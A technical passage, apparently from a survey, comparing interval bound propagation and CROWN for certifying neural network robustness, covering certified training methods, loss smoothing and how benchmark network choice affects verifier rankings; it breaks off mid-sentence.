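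The condition is easy to violate. In the example with the dead neuron, CROWN's adaptive rule produced the hidden interval [−2, 1], while IBP produced [−2, 0]. Suppose a verifier keeps CROWN's interval and optimises only the slopes in the final backward pass. The dead neuron's upper line is then (z₂ + 2)/3, where z₂ = −ReLU(z) is its input. The best slope for the first neuron is 0, which proves z₂ ≤ 0 and leaves an upper bound of 2/3 on the output, whereas IBP gives the exact answer, 0. The verifier removes this error only if it also optimises the slopes it uses to bound the hidden neurons, or if it uses IBP's interval when it is tighter.

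Xu and colleagues optimise the hidden intervals together with the output bound, which is how their method can sometimes give a tighter bound than an LP whose intervals stay fixed. This requires more computation. *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026) reports that slope optimisation takes one full backward pass per gradient step. A short run that starts from the adaptive rule may also not reach the best slopes, so the guarantee for the optimum doesn't automatically apply to it.

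### Keeping the better of two bounds

A safeguard that needs less computation is to run IBP as well and keep the higher of the two lower bounds on each margin. Both bounds are valid, so the higher one is too, and it can't be worse than IBP's. Running IBP adds almost no computation to CROWN. On the MNIST network of Zhang and colleagues at ε = 0.3, keeping the higher bound would reduce the verified error from CROWN's 65.26% to at most 10.68%.

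The combination can verify an image that neither method verifies alone, because IBP may prove a positive margin over some classes and CROWN over the rest.

Zhang and colleagues use a related combination in a training loss. They take a weighted average of the margin bounds from IBP and CROWN-IBP, which is still a valid lower bound. For verification, the maximum of the two bounds is preferable because it is at least as high as any weighted average.

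A verifier can apply the same idea to each hidden neuron by keeping the larger of the two lower bounds and the smaller of the two upper bounds. For the dead neuron, this gives [−2, 0], which correctly identifies it as inactive. Combining the intervals also helps on naturally trained networks, where CROWN's are usually narrower, so the verifier doesn't need to know how the network was trained. But the verifier must still compare the two methods' output bounds to guarantee a result no worse than IBP's. For example, if the output is ReLU(z) and both methods bound z between −1 and 2, the adaptive rule still gives a lower bound of −1, while IBP gives 0.

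### What current verifiers do

*Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) describes how α,β-CROWN, a verifier built on these methods, uses α-CROWN with optimised slopes for incomplete verification. If the bounds are not tight enough, the tool turns to branch and bound, which splits the problem into smaller cases. A tutorial, *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), describes the same sequence. Unlike in plain CROWN, a poor initial slope therefore doesn't determine the tool's final answer.

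Implementations of α-CROWN can differ in how they compute the intervals for hidden layers. The algorithm in *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* first computes an interval for each layer with IBP and then optimises the slopes. This is safe on an IBP-trained network, because the intervals already identify the dead neurons, but it can loosen the bounds on a naturally trained network, as the earlier comparison of CROWN-IBP with CROWN-LBP showed.

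The older behaviour is still available as CROWN or DeepPoly. The same paper describes DeepPoly as α-CROWN with no optimisation steps and each slope set to 0 or 1 by a heuristic. Zhang, Lyu, Jovanović and their colleagues all used fixed slopes of this kind in their measurements. They showed that the reversal can be very large for plain CROWN, but they didn't measure how much of it would remain after a realistic number of optimisation steps.

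## Training methods between the extremes

Many certified training methods use interval bounds for only part of the loss, part of the network or part of the input box. The networks they produce fall between the adversarially trained and IBP-trained networks in the earlier sections, and so does how much a better verifier can improve on IBP.

### Five methods on one scale

Mao and colleagues measured local τ on CIFAR-10 for five training methods, using the same four-layer convolutional architecture for each. "Accuracy" in the table means accuracy on unperturbed images.

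| Training | τ, 2/255 | Accuracy | Certified | τ, 8/255 | Accuracy | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 0.001 | 81.2% | – | 0.007 | 69.3% | – |
| COLT | 0.009 | 78.4% | 60.7% | 0.057 | 51.7% | 26.7% |
| IBP-R | 0.033 | 78.2% | 62.0% | 0.124 | 51.4% | 27.9% |
| SABR | 0.182 | 75.6% | 57.7% | 0.950 | 48.2% | 31.2% |
| IBP | 0.803 | 63.0% | 51.3% | 0.977 | 42.2% | 31.0% |

(The accuracies for COLT and IBP-R come from earlier papers.)

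COLT, which Balunović and Vechev introduced in 2020, trains the network in stages, layer by layer. At each stage, it computes a convex region containing all the values that can reach a layer, uses PGD to search that region for a point with high loss, and trains the later layers on that point.

IBP-R trains on adversarial examples and adds a penalty computed from interval bounds. The penalty is weak, so the intervals become only slightly tighter.

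SABR uses an attack to choose a smaller box, of radius λε, inside the permitted one. It then computes the IBP loss on that box, so the loss is no longer a guaranteed bound for the whole permitted box.

Local τ is the ratio of CROWN's bound width to IBP's for very small boxes. On such boxes, CROWN's bounds would therefore be about 1,000 times narrower than IBP's after PGD training at 2/255, about 110 times after COLT, 30 times after IBP-R, 5.5 times after SABR and only 1.25 times after IBP training. These figures are rough, and the ratios at the full radius may be quite different.

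Networks trained with the same method can fall at very different points on this scale. SABR's τ is 0.182 at 2/255, which leaves CROWN plenty of room to improve on IBP. At 8/255 it is 0.950, almost the same as for IBP training.

At both radii, accuracy on unperturbed images falls as τ rises, but certified accuracy follows a different pattern. At 2/255, IBP-R, whose τ is only 0.033, has the highest certified accuracy. At 8/255, SABR and IBP are about three points ahead of the other two methods.

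The order also depends on the architecture. On a larger seven-layer network at 2/255, Mao and colleagues certified 62.84% of the images with SABR training, 60.87% with IBP-R and 55.85% with IBP, so SABR overtook IBP-R. At 8/255, SABR and IBP were again nearly equal, at 34.12% and 34.17%.

### Why tightness follows the propagated box

In a linear network, the IBP radius that SABR penalises is |W_L| ⋯ |W₁| λε, so how strongly training discourages cancelling paths depends on the size of the propagated box, λε. The full radius ε mainly affects where the attack can place that box. For example, with ε = 8/255 and λ = 0.25, SABR propagates a box the same size as the one IBP training uses at ε = 2/255.

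Mao and colleagues tested this on the small network CNN3 by varying ε for three values of λ. On CIFAR-10, τ depended mainly on the box size, λε. The same was true on MNIST, except at radii above 0.2, and networks with a smaller ε had a slightly higher τ at the same box size.

Another experiment varied λ on the seven-layer network with ε fixed at 2/255. Setting λ = 1 gives IBP training and λ = 0 gives PGD training. Lowering λ from 1 improved both ordinary and certified accuracy until λ reached 0.4, where τ fell below 0.5. Over this range, the complete verifier MN-BAB certified more images even though IBP's bounds became less accurate.

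TAPS, another method, divides the network instead of the input box. It uses IBP to bound the output of the early layers, then runs PGD inside the resulting box to find a bad input for the later layers. Mao and colleagues measured τ for STAPS, a variant that starts from SABR's smaller box. Moving more ReLU layers into the part that PGD handles lowered τ and raised both accuracies. The effect was smaller than that of changing λ, because STAPS with no ReLU layers in that part is the same as SABR, which already has a lower τ than IBP training.

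MTL-IBP combines a loss on adversarial examples with a loss on IBP bounds. Changing the weight on the IBP loss probably moves a network along the same scale, but Mao and colleagues don't report τ for this method.

### Matching the verifier to the training method

Jovanović and colleagues tested whether every network, like the IBP-trained ones, suits the verifier whose bounds it was trained on. They trained MNIST networks with each of five relaxations and certified each network with all five. The next table gives the percentage of images certified on the three-layer convolutional network at ε = 0.3. It includes the IBP-trained network from the previous section and is again based on the assumption that the published CROWN and DeepZ headings are swapped.

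| Training | IBP | hBox | CROWN-IBP | CROWN | DeepZ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 86.8 | 86.8 | 64.9 | 46.7 | 12.4 |
| hBox | 83.7 | 83.7 | 73.4 | 50.3 | 26.3 |
| CROWN-IBP | 0 | 0.2 | 75.4 | 67.6 | 59.5 |
| CROWN | 0 | 0.3 | 55.1 | 70.2 | 65.2 |
| DeepZ | 0.4 | 25.8 | 60.9 | 74.0 | 69.8 |
| CROWN-IBP, then IBP | 86.6 | 86.6 | 78.0 | 60.3 | 32.8 |

The claim holds well for networks trained with a single relaxation. On 17 of the 20 such networks, which span two architectures and two radii, no other method certified over 0.1 percentage points more than the relaxation used in training.

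The three exceptions are all DeepZ-trained networks, on which CROWN certified more images than DeepZ, by up to 4.2 points in the table. These results also apply to training with Wong and Kolter's bound, the convex adversarial polytope, because it is equivalent to DeepZ. Linear verifiers generally work well on networks trained with either bound, and CROWN is usually slightly better than the bound used in training.

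The choice of verifier matters much more after CROWN training than after IBP training. On the convolutional network trained with IBP for ε = 0.1, all five verifiers certified between 92.3% and 94.7% of the images. On the network trained with CROWN for the same radius, CROWN certified 94.5% and IBP only 0.1%.

At a small radius, CROWN's error at unstable neurons is small, so CROWN can still verify an IBP-trained network. CROWN training doesn't penalise cancelling paths, and IBP can't verify a network full of them. A different lower line would also stop CROWN from doing worse than IBP on the IBP-trained network, as the previous section showed, but IBP has no comparable setting.

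The hybrid in the last row of the table starts with the CROWN-IBP loss and gradually changes to the IBP loss. The finished network suits IBP, but CROWN certifies 60.3% of the images on it, compared with 46.7% on the network trained with IBP throughout. The early phase seems to have a lasting effect, although the two networks also differ in other training settings.

Jovanović and colleagues also plotted the bounds for one image on six fully connected networks as they slightly shifted the first-layer weights. The relaxation used in training again typically gave the tightest bound. One image is weak evidence, but the plots show the pattern in the bounds themselves, not only in the number of images certified.

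### The paradox of certified training

Training with a tighter verifier can lead to fewer certified images. In the table, IBP training certified 86.8% of the images, while training with CROWN, a tighter verifier, certified only 70.2%, with each network tested by the verifier used to train it. Jovanović and colleagues call this pattern the paradox of certified training.

A better verifier couldn't close this gap. PGD left the CROWN-trained network's answer unchanged on only 84.3% of the images, so even a perfect verifier could certify no more than that. The IBP-trained network's certified accuracy was already higher than that.

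Random variation is also too small to explain the difference. Ten IBP training runs with different random seeds gave an average certified accuracy of 86.1%, with a standard deviation of 0.56 points. The published 86.8% is the best of the ten. CROWN training required too much computation to repeat in the same way.

With a perfect optimiser, training with a provably tighter relaxation could never do worse. On the weights where the looser method certifies the most images, the tighter method certifies at least as many, and it may certify more on other weights. hBox is provably tighter than IBP, yet training with it certified only 83.7%. Jovanović and colleagues therefore look for the cause in the optimisation and identify two properties that make a training loss hard to minimise.

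In the previous section's example, CROWN's lower bound on ReLU(x + w) + 1 is discontinuous in w, dropping from 1 to w as soon as w is positive. At w = 0.01, the bound's gradient is positive, so following it increases w. Reducing w to 0 would raise the bound from 0.01 to 1, but the gradient doesn't reflect this jump.

hBox has jumps of its own. Suppose two neurons both compute ReLU(x + w), with x between −1 and 1, and the output is their difference, which is always zero. While the neurons are unstable, hBox bounds them separately and gives a lower bound of −1 − w, which approaches −2 as w approaches 1. At w = 1 the neurons become active, hBox keeps the dependency between them, and the bound jumps to 0.

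The tight rule fixes CROWN's lower line at zero. This removes the jump between slopes but creates another where a neuron becomes active and the lower line changes from 0 to z. IBP and DeepZ have no jumps. DeepZ's slope, u/(u − l), changes smoothly to 1 as a neuron becomes active and to 0 as it becomes dead.

**Sensitivity.** If the first-layer weights move by an amount δ in a fixed direction, IBP's bounds are piecewise linear in δ. CROWN and DeepZ also divide by u − l for every unstable neuron, then multiply and add the resulting fractions from layer to layer. Their bounds are therefore ratios of polynomials in δ, which can have many local optima.

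For a network with three linear layers and M neurons in each, Jovanović and colleagues show that the degree of these polynomials can be as high as 6M², or 60,000 for M = 100. With five linear layers the limit is 54M⁴. These are worst-case limits, so the actual loss may be much simpler.

Of the five relaxations, only IBP is both continuous and insensitive. At large radii, it gave the best certified accuracy in five of six combinations of dataset and architecture. The exception was a fully connected FashionMNIST network, where CROWN-IBP certified 41.1% and IBP 40.4%, a difference smaller than the variation in IBP's results across random seeds.

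Five relaxations are too few to separate the effects of tightness, continuity and sensitivity, so Jovanović and colleagues also made IBP deliberately looser. They widened every interval before each ReLU by ω on both sides, which keeps the loss continuous. Certified accuracy on the convolutional MNIST network fell from 85.4% at ω = 0.01 to 80.0% at ω = 1 and 13.4% at ω = 5. Looseness by itself therefore lowers certified accuracy, and IBP succeeds despite being loose.

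Other versions tested widen the intervals by less but introduce jumps. At ω = 1, the version with the fewest jumps reached 81.8%, slightly better than the continuous one, while the version with the most reached only 57.0%. Tighter bounds can therefore make up for a few jumps, but not for many. This is the clearest evidence that discontinuity itself harms training, although it comes from artificial relaxations on one network.

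The paradox appears mainly at large radii. On the fully connected MNIST network at ε = 0.1, DeepZ training certified 92.5% of the images, CROWN training 91.6% and IBP training 89.5%. At ε = 0.3, IBP training certified the most images, with 74.0%, compared with 64.2% for DeepZ and 57.3% for CROWN.

### Smoothing the loss

If jumps and local optima are the problem, averaging the loss over nearby weights should help. Balauca, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations*, replace the training loss L(θ) by

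L_σ(θ) = the average of L(θ + v),

where v is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ added to every weight. They prove that the smoothed loss is continuous and differentiable as long as the original doesn't grow too fast. In the example with ReLU(x + w) + 1, smoothing with σ = 0.1 turns the jump into a steep slope. At w = 0.01, the gradient of the smoothed bound now favours a smaller w, which is the shorter way to a better bound.

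Too small a σ adds too little noise to remove poor local optima, and too large a σ can flatten the loss or move its minimum.

The average has no simple formula, so Balauca and colleagues estimate its gradient in two ways. PGPE adds random noise to the weights, subtracts the same noise from them, and compares the two losses. It combines many of these comparisons into an estimated gradient. PGPE needs no derivatives, but some of the experiments with it took over a week on eight graphics processors. RGS averages the ordinary gradients at a few noisy copies of the weights and can be up to 40 times faster. But it doesn't always recover the gradient of the smoothed loss, because averaging gradients leaves out the jumps. In the example, RGS would still increase w.

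The next table gives certified accuracy for the small network CNN3. "Ordinary" means standard gradient training.

| Setting | IBP, ordinary | IBP, PGPE | CROWN, ordinary | CROWN, PGPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ε = 0.1 | 91.23% | 87.02% | 90.04% | 91.53% |
| MNIST, ε = 0.3 | 77.23% | 74.00% | 66.69% | 74.28% |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 2/255 | 37.69% | 34.09% | 36.72% | 38.95% |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | 25.72% | 21.75% | 22.97% | 22.19% |

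With PGPE, CROWN training beats IBP training in all four settings, as the optimisation account predicts. But the ranking reverses partly because IBP training does worse with PGPE. At 8/255, CROWN training does worse with it too, and ordinary IBP training is still the best method at both large radii.

Balauca and colleagues also start PGPE from a PGD-trained network, whereas ordinary training starts from random weights. Interval bounds are usually very loose on PGD-trained networks, so starting from one may put IBP at a disadvantage.

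RGS made it possible to train a larger five-layer network, CNN5. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, certified accuracy was 45.36% with IBP training, 53.16% with ordinary CROWN training and 54.91% with CROWN and RGS. Most of the gain over IBP therefore came from the tighter relaxation, with smoothing adding 1.75 points. On MNIST at ε = 0.1, smoothing accounted for most of the gain, raising CROWN training from 95.95% to 97.15%, compared with 95.82% for IBP.

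At large radii, CROWN with RGS did worse than IBP on CNN5. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, it certified 25.25% of the images, while IBP certified 29.12%. When Balauca and colleagues started from the IBP-trained weights and continued training with CROWN and RGS, they reached 29.25%. They suggest that large radii require the strong regularisation that IBP provides.

IBP also remains the usual choice because it needs less computation. Even with RGS, CROWN required too much computation to train the seven-layer network CNN7. At 2/255, MTL-IBP reached 63.24% on CNN7, while CROWN with RGS reached 59.34% on a wider version of CNN5.

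### Which networks need a complete verifier

Balauca and colleagues certified every network with MN-BAB so that the choice of training relaxation would not decide the test result. They don't report how many images IBP or CROWN alone could certify, so it is unknown whether IBP would do better than CROWN on the smoothed networks. The cross-evaluation suggests that IBP would not do better on networks trained with CROWN from the start, since smoothing changes CROWN's loss surface but adds no penalty on interval width. IBP might still do better on the networks that started from IBP-trained weights.

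The same experiments do show how often the complete verifier, MN-BAB, left an image undecided. The last column of the next table, which covers CNN5 on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, gives the share of images for which the attack found no adversarial example and MN-BAB found no proof.

| Training | Certified | Withstood the attack | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 45.36% | 45.36% | 0.00% |
| SABR | 52.11% | 52.55% | 0.44% |
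| CROWN, ordinary | 53.16% | 54.10% | 0.94% |
| CROWN, RGS | 54.91% | 56.12% | 1.21% |
| MTL-IBP | 53.81% | 55.18% | 1.37% |

MN-BAB settled every image on the IBP-trained network but left some undecided on each of the others. Those other networks were more robust and had higher certified accuracy, but they were somewhat harder to verify.

Among the networks in the τ table at the start of this section, the COLT and IBP-R networks most clearly need a stronger verifier than IBP. Their IBP intervals are tens or hundreds of times too wide, so IBP alone is unlikely to account for their certified accuracies of about 60%. The SABR network at 2/255 is a less extreme case. At 8/255, the SABR and IBP networks have such a high τ that IBP alone might certify most of the images that MN-BAB does, but Mao and colleagues report only the MN-BAB results.

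The networks of Jovanović and colleagues don't need a complete verifier to reach their published figures, because each figure comes from an incomplete one.

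## What the effect means for benchmark design

The choice of networks in a benchmark can decide which verifier ranks highest. CROWN can give looser bounds than IBP on IBP-trained networks, but its bounds are much tighter on most others.

### A ranking that depends on the pool

Suppose a benchmark pools ten networks and tests each on 100 images. Verifier A resembles IBP, and verifier B resembles CROWN with the adaptive rule. On each IBP-trained network, A verifies 80 images and B verifies 50. On each adversarially trained network, A verifies none and B verifies 30. All of these numbers are invented, and so are the averages in the table:

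| IBP-trained networks | Adversarially trained networks | A (invented) | B (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 16% | 34% |
| 4 | 6 | 32% | 38% |
| 5 | 5 | 40% | 40% |
| 6 | 4 | 48% | 42% |
| 8 | 2 | 64% | 46% |

Each verifier's performance on each kind of network is the same in every row, and only the mix of networks changes. If A leads by d₁ points on IBP-trained networks and B leads by d₂ points on the others, they tie overall when the share of IBP-trained networks is d₂/(d₁ + d₂). Both leads are 30 points here, so they tie when half the networks are IBP-trained.

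A and B can swap places only if each leads on a different kind of network. If B were full CROWN with the tight rule, it could never do worse than IBP, so A would not lead in any pool. The size of B's lead would still depend on the pool. If B verified 81 images on each IBP-trained network and 30 on each of the others, it would lead by 24.2 points with two IBP-trained networks in the pool and by 6.8 points with eight.

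### Networks that cannot separate verifiers

Some networks add almost nothing to a comparison of verifiers. On Lyu and colleagues' IBP-trained CIFAR-10 network, for example, IBP almost tied with the linear methods that used the tight rule. Someone who tested only on networks like this would conclude that linear relaxations aren't worth their extra computation.

Naturally trained networks are just as uninformative when the radius is so large that no method verifies anything. A benchmark with only such cases would make all incomplete verifiers look equally useless, even if their bounds differed greatly.

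Adding a naturally trained or IBP-trained network to a pool shrinks the differences between verifiers without changing their order. If two methods score the same on half the pool, a 20-point difference on the other half becomes a 10-point difference overall. A smaller test radius can make a naturally trained network informative again. It probably helps less on an IBP-trained network, where the interval bounds are already close to exact.

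### A large comparison split by training method

In *SoK*, a systematic review of certified robustness, Li, Xie and Li (2020) report results by training method. They trained each of seven CIFAR-10 architectures, ranging from 50 to about 200,000 neurons, once with PGD and once with CROWN-IBP, both at 8/255. They ran 17 deterministic verifiers on every network at the same radius, using 100 test images and a limit of 60 seconds per image. They didn't include any naturally trained networks.

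The table gives the percentage of images that IBP and CROWN certified. "Limit" is the percentage that the network still classified correctly under a PGD attack.

| Architecture | PGD-trained: IBP | CROWN | Limit | CROWN-IBP-trained: IBP | CROWN | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected A | 0 | 15 | 22 | 27 | 27 | 28 |
| Fully connected B | 0 | 6 | 23 | 25 | 20 | 26 |
| Fully connected C | 0 | 0 | 19 | 30 | 22 | 34 |
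| Convolutional A | 0 | 8 | 34 | 34 | 33 | 34 |
| Convolutional B | 0 | 1 | 33 | 35 | 20 | 39 |
| Convolutional C | 0 | 0 | 36 | 38 | 0 | 40 |
| Convolutional D | 0 | 0 | 41 | 28 | 0 | 31 |
| Average | 0 | 4.3 | 29.7 | 31.0 | 17.4 | 33.1 |

On average, CROWN leads by 4.3 points on the PGD-trained networks, and IBP leads by 13.6 points on the CROWN-IBP-trained ones. By the formula above, the two verifiers would tie in a pool where 24% of the networks were trained with CROWN-IBP. So the swap in the invented example can also happen with real results.

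The tie also depends on the time limit. Li and colleagues count a timeout as a failure, so a score of zero can mean that a verifier was too loose or too slow. On convolutional network C with CROWN-IBP training, CROWN certified nothing, but DeepPoly, which computes almost the same bound, certified 7%. CROWN's zero may be due more to its running time than to its bounds. Without the two largest architectures, the tie moves from 24% to 51%.

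The full results contain both kinds of uninformative network. On three of the PGD-trained networks, none of the 17 verifiers certified any image, although 19, 36 and 41 of the 100 images withstood the attack. On the smallest CROWN-IBP-trained network, 12 of the 17 verifiers each certified 27 images, one below the limit.

Li and colleagues warn that verifiers often do poorly on networks trained for a different verification method, but they also rank families of verifiers on a single scale of tightness, with interval bounds below the linear bounds of CROWN and DeepPoly. Interval bounds rank low because of benchmark results, not a proof, so their position could change with the networks. The ranking fits the PGD-trained networks in the study, but IBP certified more images than CROWN on four of the five CROWN-IBP-trained networks where CROWN certified at least one.

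### Where VNN-COMP's image classifiers come from

VNN-COMP is a competition for verification tools that has run annually since 2020. Its leading tools combine linear bounds with branch and bound, so its rankings don't compare IBP and CROWN directly. The rankings still depend on how the benchmark designers trained the networks.

Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, list 24 benchmarks in the regular track. Several are image-classification benchmarks from earlier years, which Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, describe as follows:

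| Benchmark | Networks | Training | Test radius | Choice of images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT (CIFAR-10) | 2 vision transformers | One with PGD at 2/255, one with PGD at 1/255 plus an IBP loss of weight 0.01 | 1/255 | Excludes images that PGD can attack or a CROWN-like method easily verifies |
| CIFAR-100 | 2 residual networks | Uses CROWN bounds | Not given | Excludes images that plain CROWN verifies |
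| TinyImageNet | 1 residual network | Not given | Not given | Similar to CIFAR-100 |
| CORA (MNIST, SVHN, CIFAR-10) | 9 fully connected networks | Standard, IBP or set-based | Not given | No filter described |
| Traffic signs | 3 binarised networks | 30 epochs, no robust training mentioned | 1, 3, 5, 10 and 15 | Random |

For the details of CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, Kaulen and colleagues refer readers to the report on the 2022 competition.

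Filtering out the images that plain CROWN can verify makes sense in a contest between complete tools, because those images won't separate the tools. But it makes the remaining images unsuitable for comparing incomplete verifiers. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that CROWN verifies 60 of 100 images, IBP verifies 50, and 45 images are verified by both. Filtering leaves 40 images, and IBP verifies five of them while CROWN verifies none. IBP now appears to be the better verifier, although it verified fewer images in the full set.

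The CORA benchmark is close to a controlled experiment on training methods. It uses one architecture, with seven layers of 250 neurons, across three datasets and three training methods. One of these methods, set-based training, propagates zonotopes, the type of region that DeepZ also uses. However, the competition combines the results from all nine networks into one score per tool. The organisers publish each tool's result files, so anyone could split the results by training method without rerunning the tools.

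The scoring rules also affect the mix of networks. Every benchmark has the same weight, regardless of how many instances it contains. A benchmark enters the regular track if at least half of the participating teams vote for it, so the teams' votes help determine how much each training method counts.

On each benchmark, the best tool receives 100 points and the others receive a proportional share, so even a nearly impossible benchmark can have a large effect on the overall scores. If one tool solves a single instance out of 60 and the others solve none, it gains 100 points on each of the others, the same lead it would gain by solving all 60.

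ReluSplitter is one of two recent additions that address the problem of uninformative instances. It rewrites an existing network so that some stable neurons become unstable, without changing the function the network computes. The network's true robustness stays the same, but proving it becomes harder. Verification difficulty therefore depends on how the weights represent a function, as well as on the function itself.

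SuperSimple, a baseline tool in the 2026 competition, first searches for an adversarial example with PGD and then tries CROWN and α-CROWN. Ladner and colleagues explain that if SuperSimple solves almost every instance in a benchmark, the benchmark is probably too easy to measure progress. A baseline that ran only IBP would also be useful. If it verified nearly as many instances as the winning tool, the benchmark would consist mostly of networks with tight intervals.

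### Why a method's name does not fix the network

Splitting results by training method is not straightforward, because the kind of network a method produces depends on its settings. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) shows how much those settings matter.

Certified training usually trades accuracy on unperturbed images for certified accuracy. Earlier papers mostly reported one setting per method, which gives only one point on this trade-off. Kaulen and colleagues looked for each method's Pareto front, the set of results where neither accuracy can rise without the other falling. They compared IBP, CROWN-IBP, SABR and MTL-IBP on the seven-layer network CNN7, using CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and 8/255 and TinyImageNet at 1/255.

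They searched with Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses it to choose the next settings. They ran each search for 100 trials and repeated it with three random seeds. To estimate certified accuracy during the search, they used IBP, CROWN-IBP and CROWN, running the slower methods only when the faster ones failed to verify an image. They then evaluated the best networks with α,β-CROWN, allowing up to 1,000 seconds per image.

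Using several verifiers matters because the verifier that scores the trials also influences which networks the search keeps. A search that relied on IBP alone would reject networks with loose intervals, even if a complete verifier could certify them.

The search showed that many published results came from poorly tuned settings. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, SABR gained more than 1% in both ordinary and certified accuracy, and CROWN-IBP's ordinary accuracy rose by nearly 6% over the best published result. On TinyImageNet, MTL-IBP gained about 2% in both accuracies. At 8/255, the gains were mainly in ordinary accuracy, and all four methods contributed to the combined Pareto front. The newer methods' advantage over IBP was therefore smaller than earlier comparisons had suggested.

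These figures probably overestimate accuracy on new images. Kaulen and colleagues tuned the settings on the test set to make their results comparable with earlier work, a practice they call problematic. When they repeated the CIFAR-10 searches with a separate validation set, every Pareto front was worse.

The paper compares training methods rather than verifiers, but the settings it tunes also affect how tight interval bounds become. These settings include the training radius, the weight on the IBP loss and SABR's relative box size λ, which can be varied to take SABR from PGD training to IBP training. A network described only as "SABR-trained" could therefore have very loose interval bounds or nearly exact ones.

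CROWN-IBP training varies in a similar way. It can gradually replace its CROWN-IBP bounds with plain IBP bounds, and Kaulen and colleagues found that the best final weight on the CROWN-IBP bounds was close to zero at 8/255 but higher at 2/255. A switch to IBP bounds during training may help explain why IBP certified none of the images on the CROWN-IBP-trained MNIST network of Jovanović and colleagues at ε = 0.3, but between 25% and 38% on the CROWN-IBP-trained networks in the *SoK* comparison. The datasets and architectures also differed, however.

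### What to report

A benchmark should report results separately for each training method and give the settings that control how much weight the interval bounds receive, such as λ for SABR and the weight on the IBP loss for MTL-IBP. Measuring local τ would be better still, because it directly measures how tight the intervals are.

Benchmark designers need to report both the training radius and the test radius. When tested at 2/255, a network trained at 8/255 is likely to have much tighter intervals than one trained at 2/255, so the test radius alone is a poor guide to which verifier will do well.

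A benchmark should test several radii, from one where most methods succeed to one where most fail, so that at least some fall in the range where the methods differ. The area under the certification curve, which Jovanović and colleagues use, summarises the results without depending on a single radius. The *SoK* comparison would be more informative at smaller radii, since three of its PGD-trained networks don't separate any of the verifiers at 8/255.

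A benchmark that includes CROWN should state the rule for the lower line and the source of the hidden neurons' bounds, because the results depend heavily on both. For α-CROWN, it should also give the number of optimisation steps and say whether they optimise the hidden neurons' bounds.

Where a complete verifier is fast enough, its results show how many of an incomplete verifier's failures come from loose bounds. On the smallest PGD-trained network in *SoK*, both complete verifiers certified 19 images, while CROWN and the LP each certified 15, so each missed at least four robust images. On the next PGD-trained network, the complete verifiers certified only one and seven images within the time limit, although 23 withstood the PGD attack. For that network, the number of images that withstood the attack is a better reference than the complete verifiers' results.

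A reference doesn't always need a long time limit. Kaulen and colleagues found that reducing the limit from 1,000 to 100 seconds per image left their CIFAR-10 Pareto fronts unchanged. For SABR at 2/255, the shorter limit reduced total verification time from 1,585 to 227 hours. But this result comes from comparing certified training methods, and a PGD-trained network may need more time.

Benchmark designers should also report timeouts separately from failed proofs, and state how many images they filtered out and with which verifier. Otherwise readers can't tell a slow method from a loose one, or a hard set of images from one filtered in a way that puts a particular method at a disadvantage.

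### The case for mirroring real use

A reasonable argument against giving every training method its own result is that a benchmark should help people choose a verifier, so its networks should resemble the ones people actually certify. If most users who need certificates train their networks to be easy to certify, IBP's success on those networks is a real advantage, and poor results on naturally trained networks at 8/255 are irrelevant to those users. On this view, a pool made up mostly of certified-trained networks isn't biased.

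Li and colleagues chose PGD-trained and certified-trained networks partly because they consider them two common types on which people use verifiers. Kaulen and colleagues argue that certified training should aim for networks that take little compute to verify, instead of relying on ever longer runs of complete verifiers. If the field follows that advice, ranking verifiers by how well they handle difficult networks will matter less to users of certified training.

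Dividing a fixed number of images among several training methods also increases the standard error of each score. With a certified accuracy of 30%, the standard error is already about 4.6 percentage points on 100 images. Running every verifier on the same images helps, because differences between two verifiers are then usually less noisy than their separate scores.

The argument for a realistic mix of networks is strongest when a benchmark is designed for a specific group of users. A general benchmark has no single correct mix, and any realistic mix changes as new training methods replace older ones. Designers can still publish an overall score weighted by expected use, as long as they state the weights and give the separate results so that readers with different networks can apply their own weights.

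## Verifying networks that were not trained to be verified

People who need a certificate often cannot control how the network was trained, for instance because a production training pipeline is hard to modify. Dathathri, Dvijotham and colleagues (2020), in *Enabling certification of verification-agnostic networks via memory-efficient semidefinite programming*, call a network verification-agnostic if its training took no account of any verifier. Naturally and adversarially trained networks both qualify. In some problems a second network, such as a generative model that varies the lighting in a photograph, defines the permitted changes to the input. The verifier must then handle that network too, even if the classifier had certified training.

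### A fragile network or a loose bound

A verifier can fail on an image because the network isn't robust there or because the bound is too loose. An attack such as PGD can tell many of these cases apart. If neither the attack nor the verifier succeeds, the image is undecided, so

verified error = PGD error + undecided share.

A better verifier can reduce only the undecided share, and not always to zero, because PGD can miss adversarial examples.

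Gowal and colleagues report PGD errors for naturally and adversarially trained networks. The "limit" columns give 100% minus the PGD error, which is the most any verifier could certify.

| Dataset | Test ε | Natural: PGD error | Limit | Adversarial: PGD error | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 27.72% | 72.28% | 1.34% | 98.66% |
| MNIST | 0.2 | 99.57% | 0.43% | 2.39% | 97.61% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 87.24% | 12.76% | 42.01% | 57.99% |
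| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 100.00% | 0% | 75.95% | 24.05% |
| SVHN | 0.01 | 94.14% | 5.86% | 29.06% | 70.94% |
| ImageNet, 64 × 64 pixels | 1/255 | 100.00% | 0% | 70.03% | 29.97% |

They could not prove a verified error below 100% for any of these networks, but the reasons differ. On the adversarially trained MNIST network at ε = 0.1, the attack succeeds on very few images, so almost all the verified error comes from missing proofs. On the naturally trained network at ε = 0.2, even a perfect verifier could certify at most 43 of the 10,000 test images. On the same network at ε = 0.1, the attack succeeds on more than a quarter of the images, but a tighter method might still certify many of the others.

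### Optimised linear bounds

A small example helps to show what each kind of method can add. Take two inputs x₁ and x₂, each between −1 and 1, and the margin

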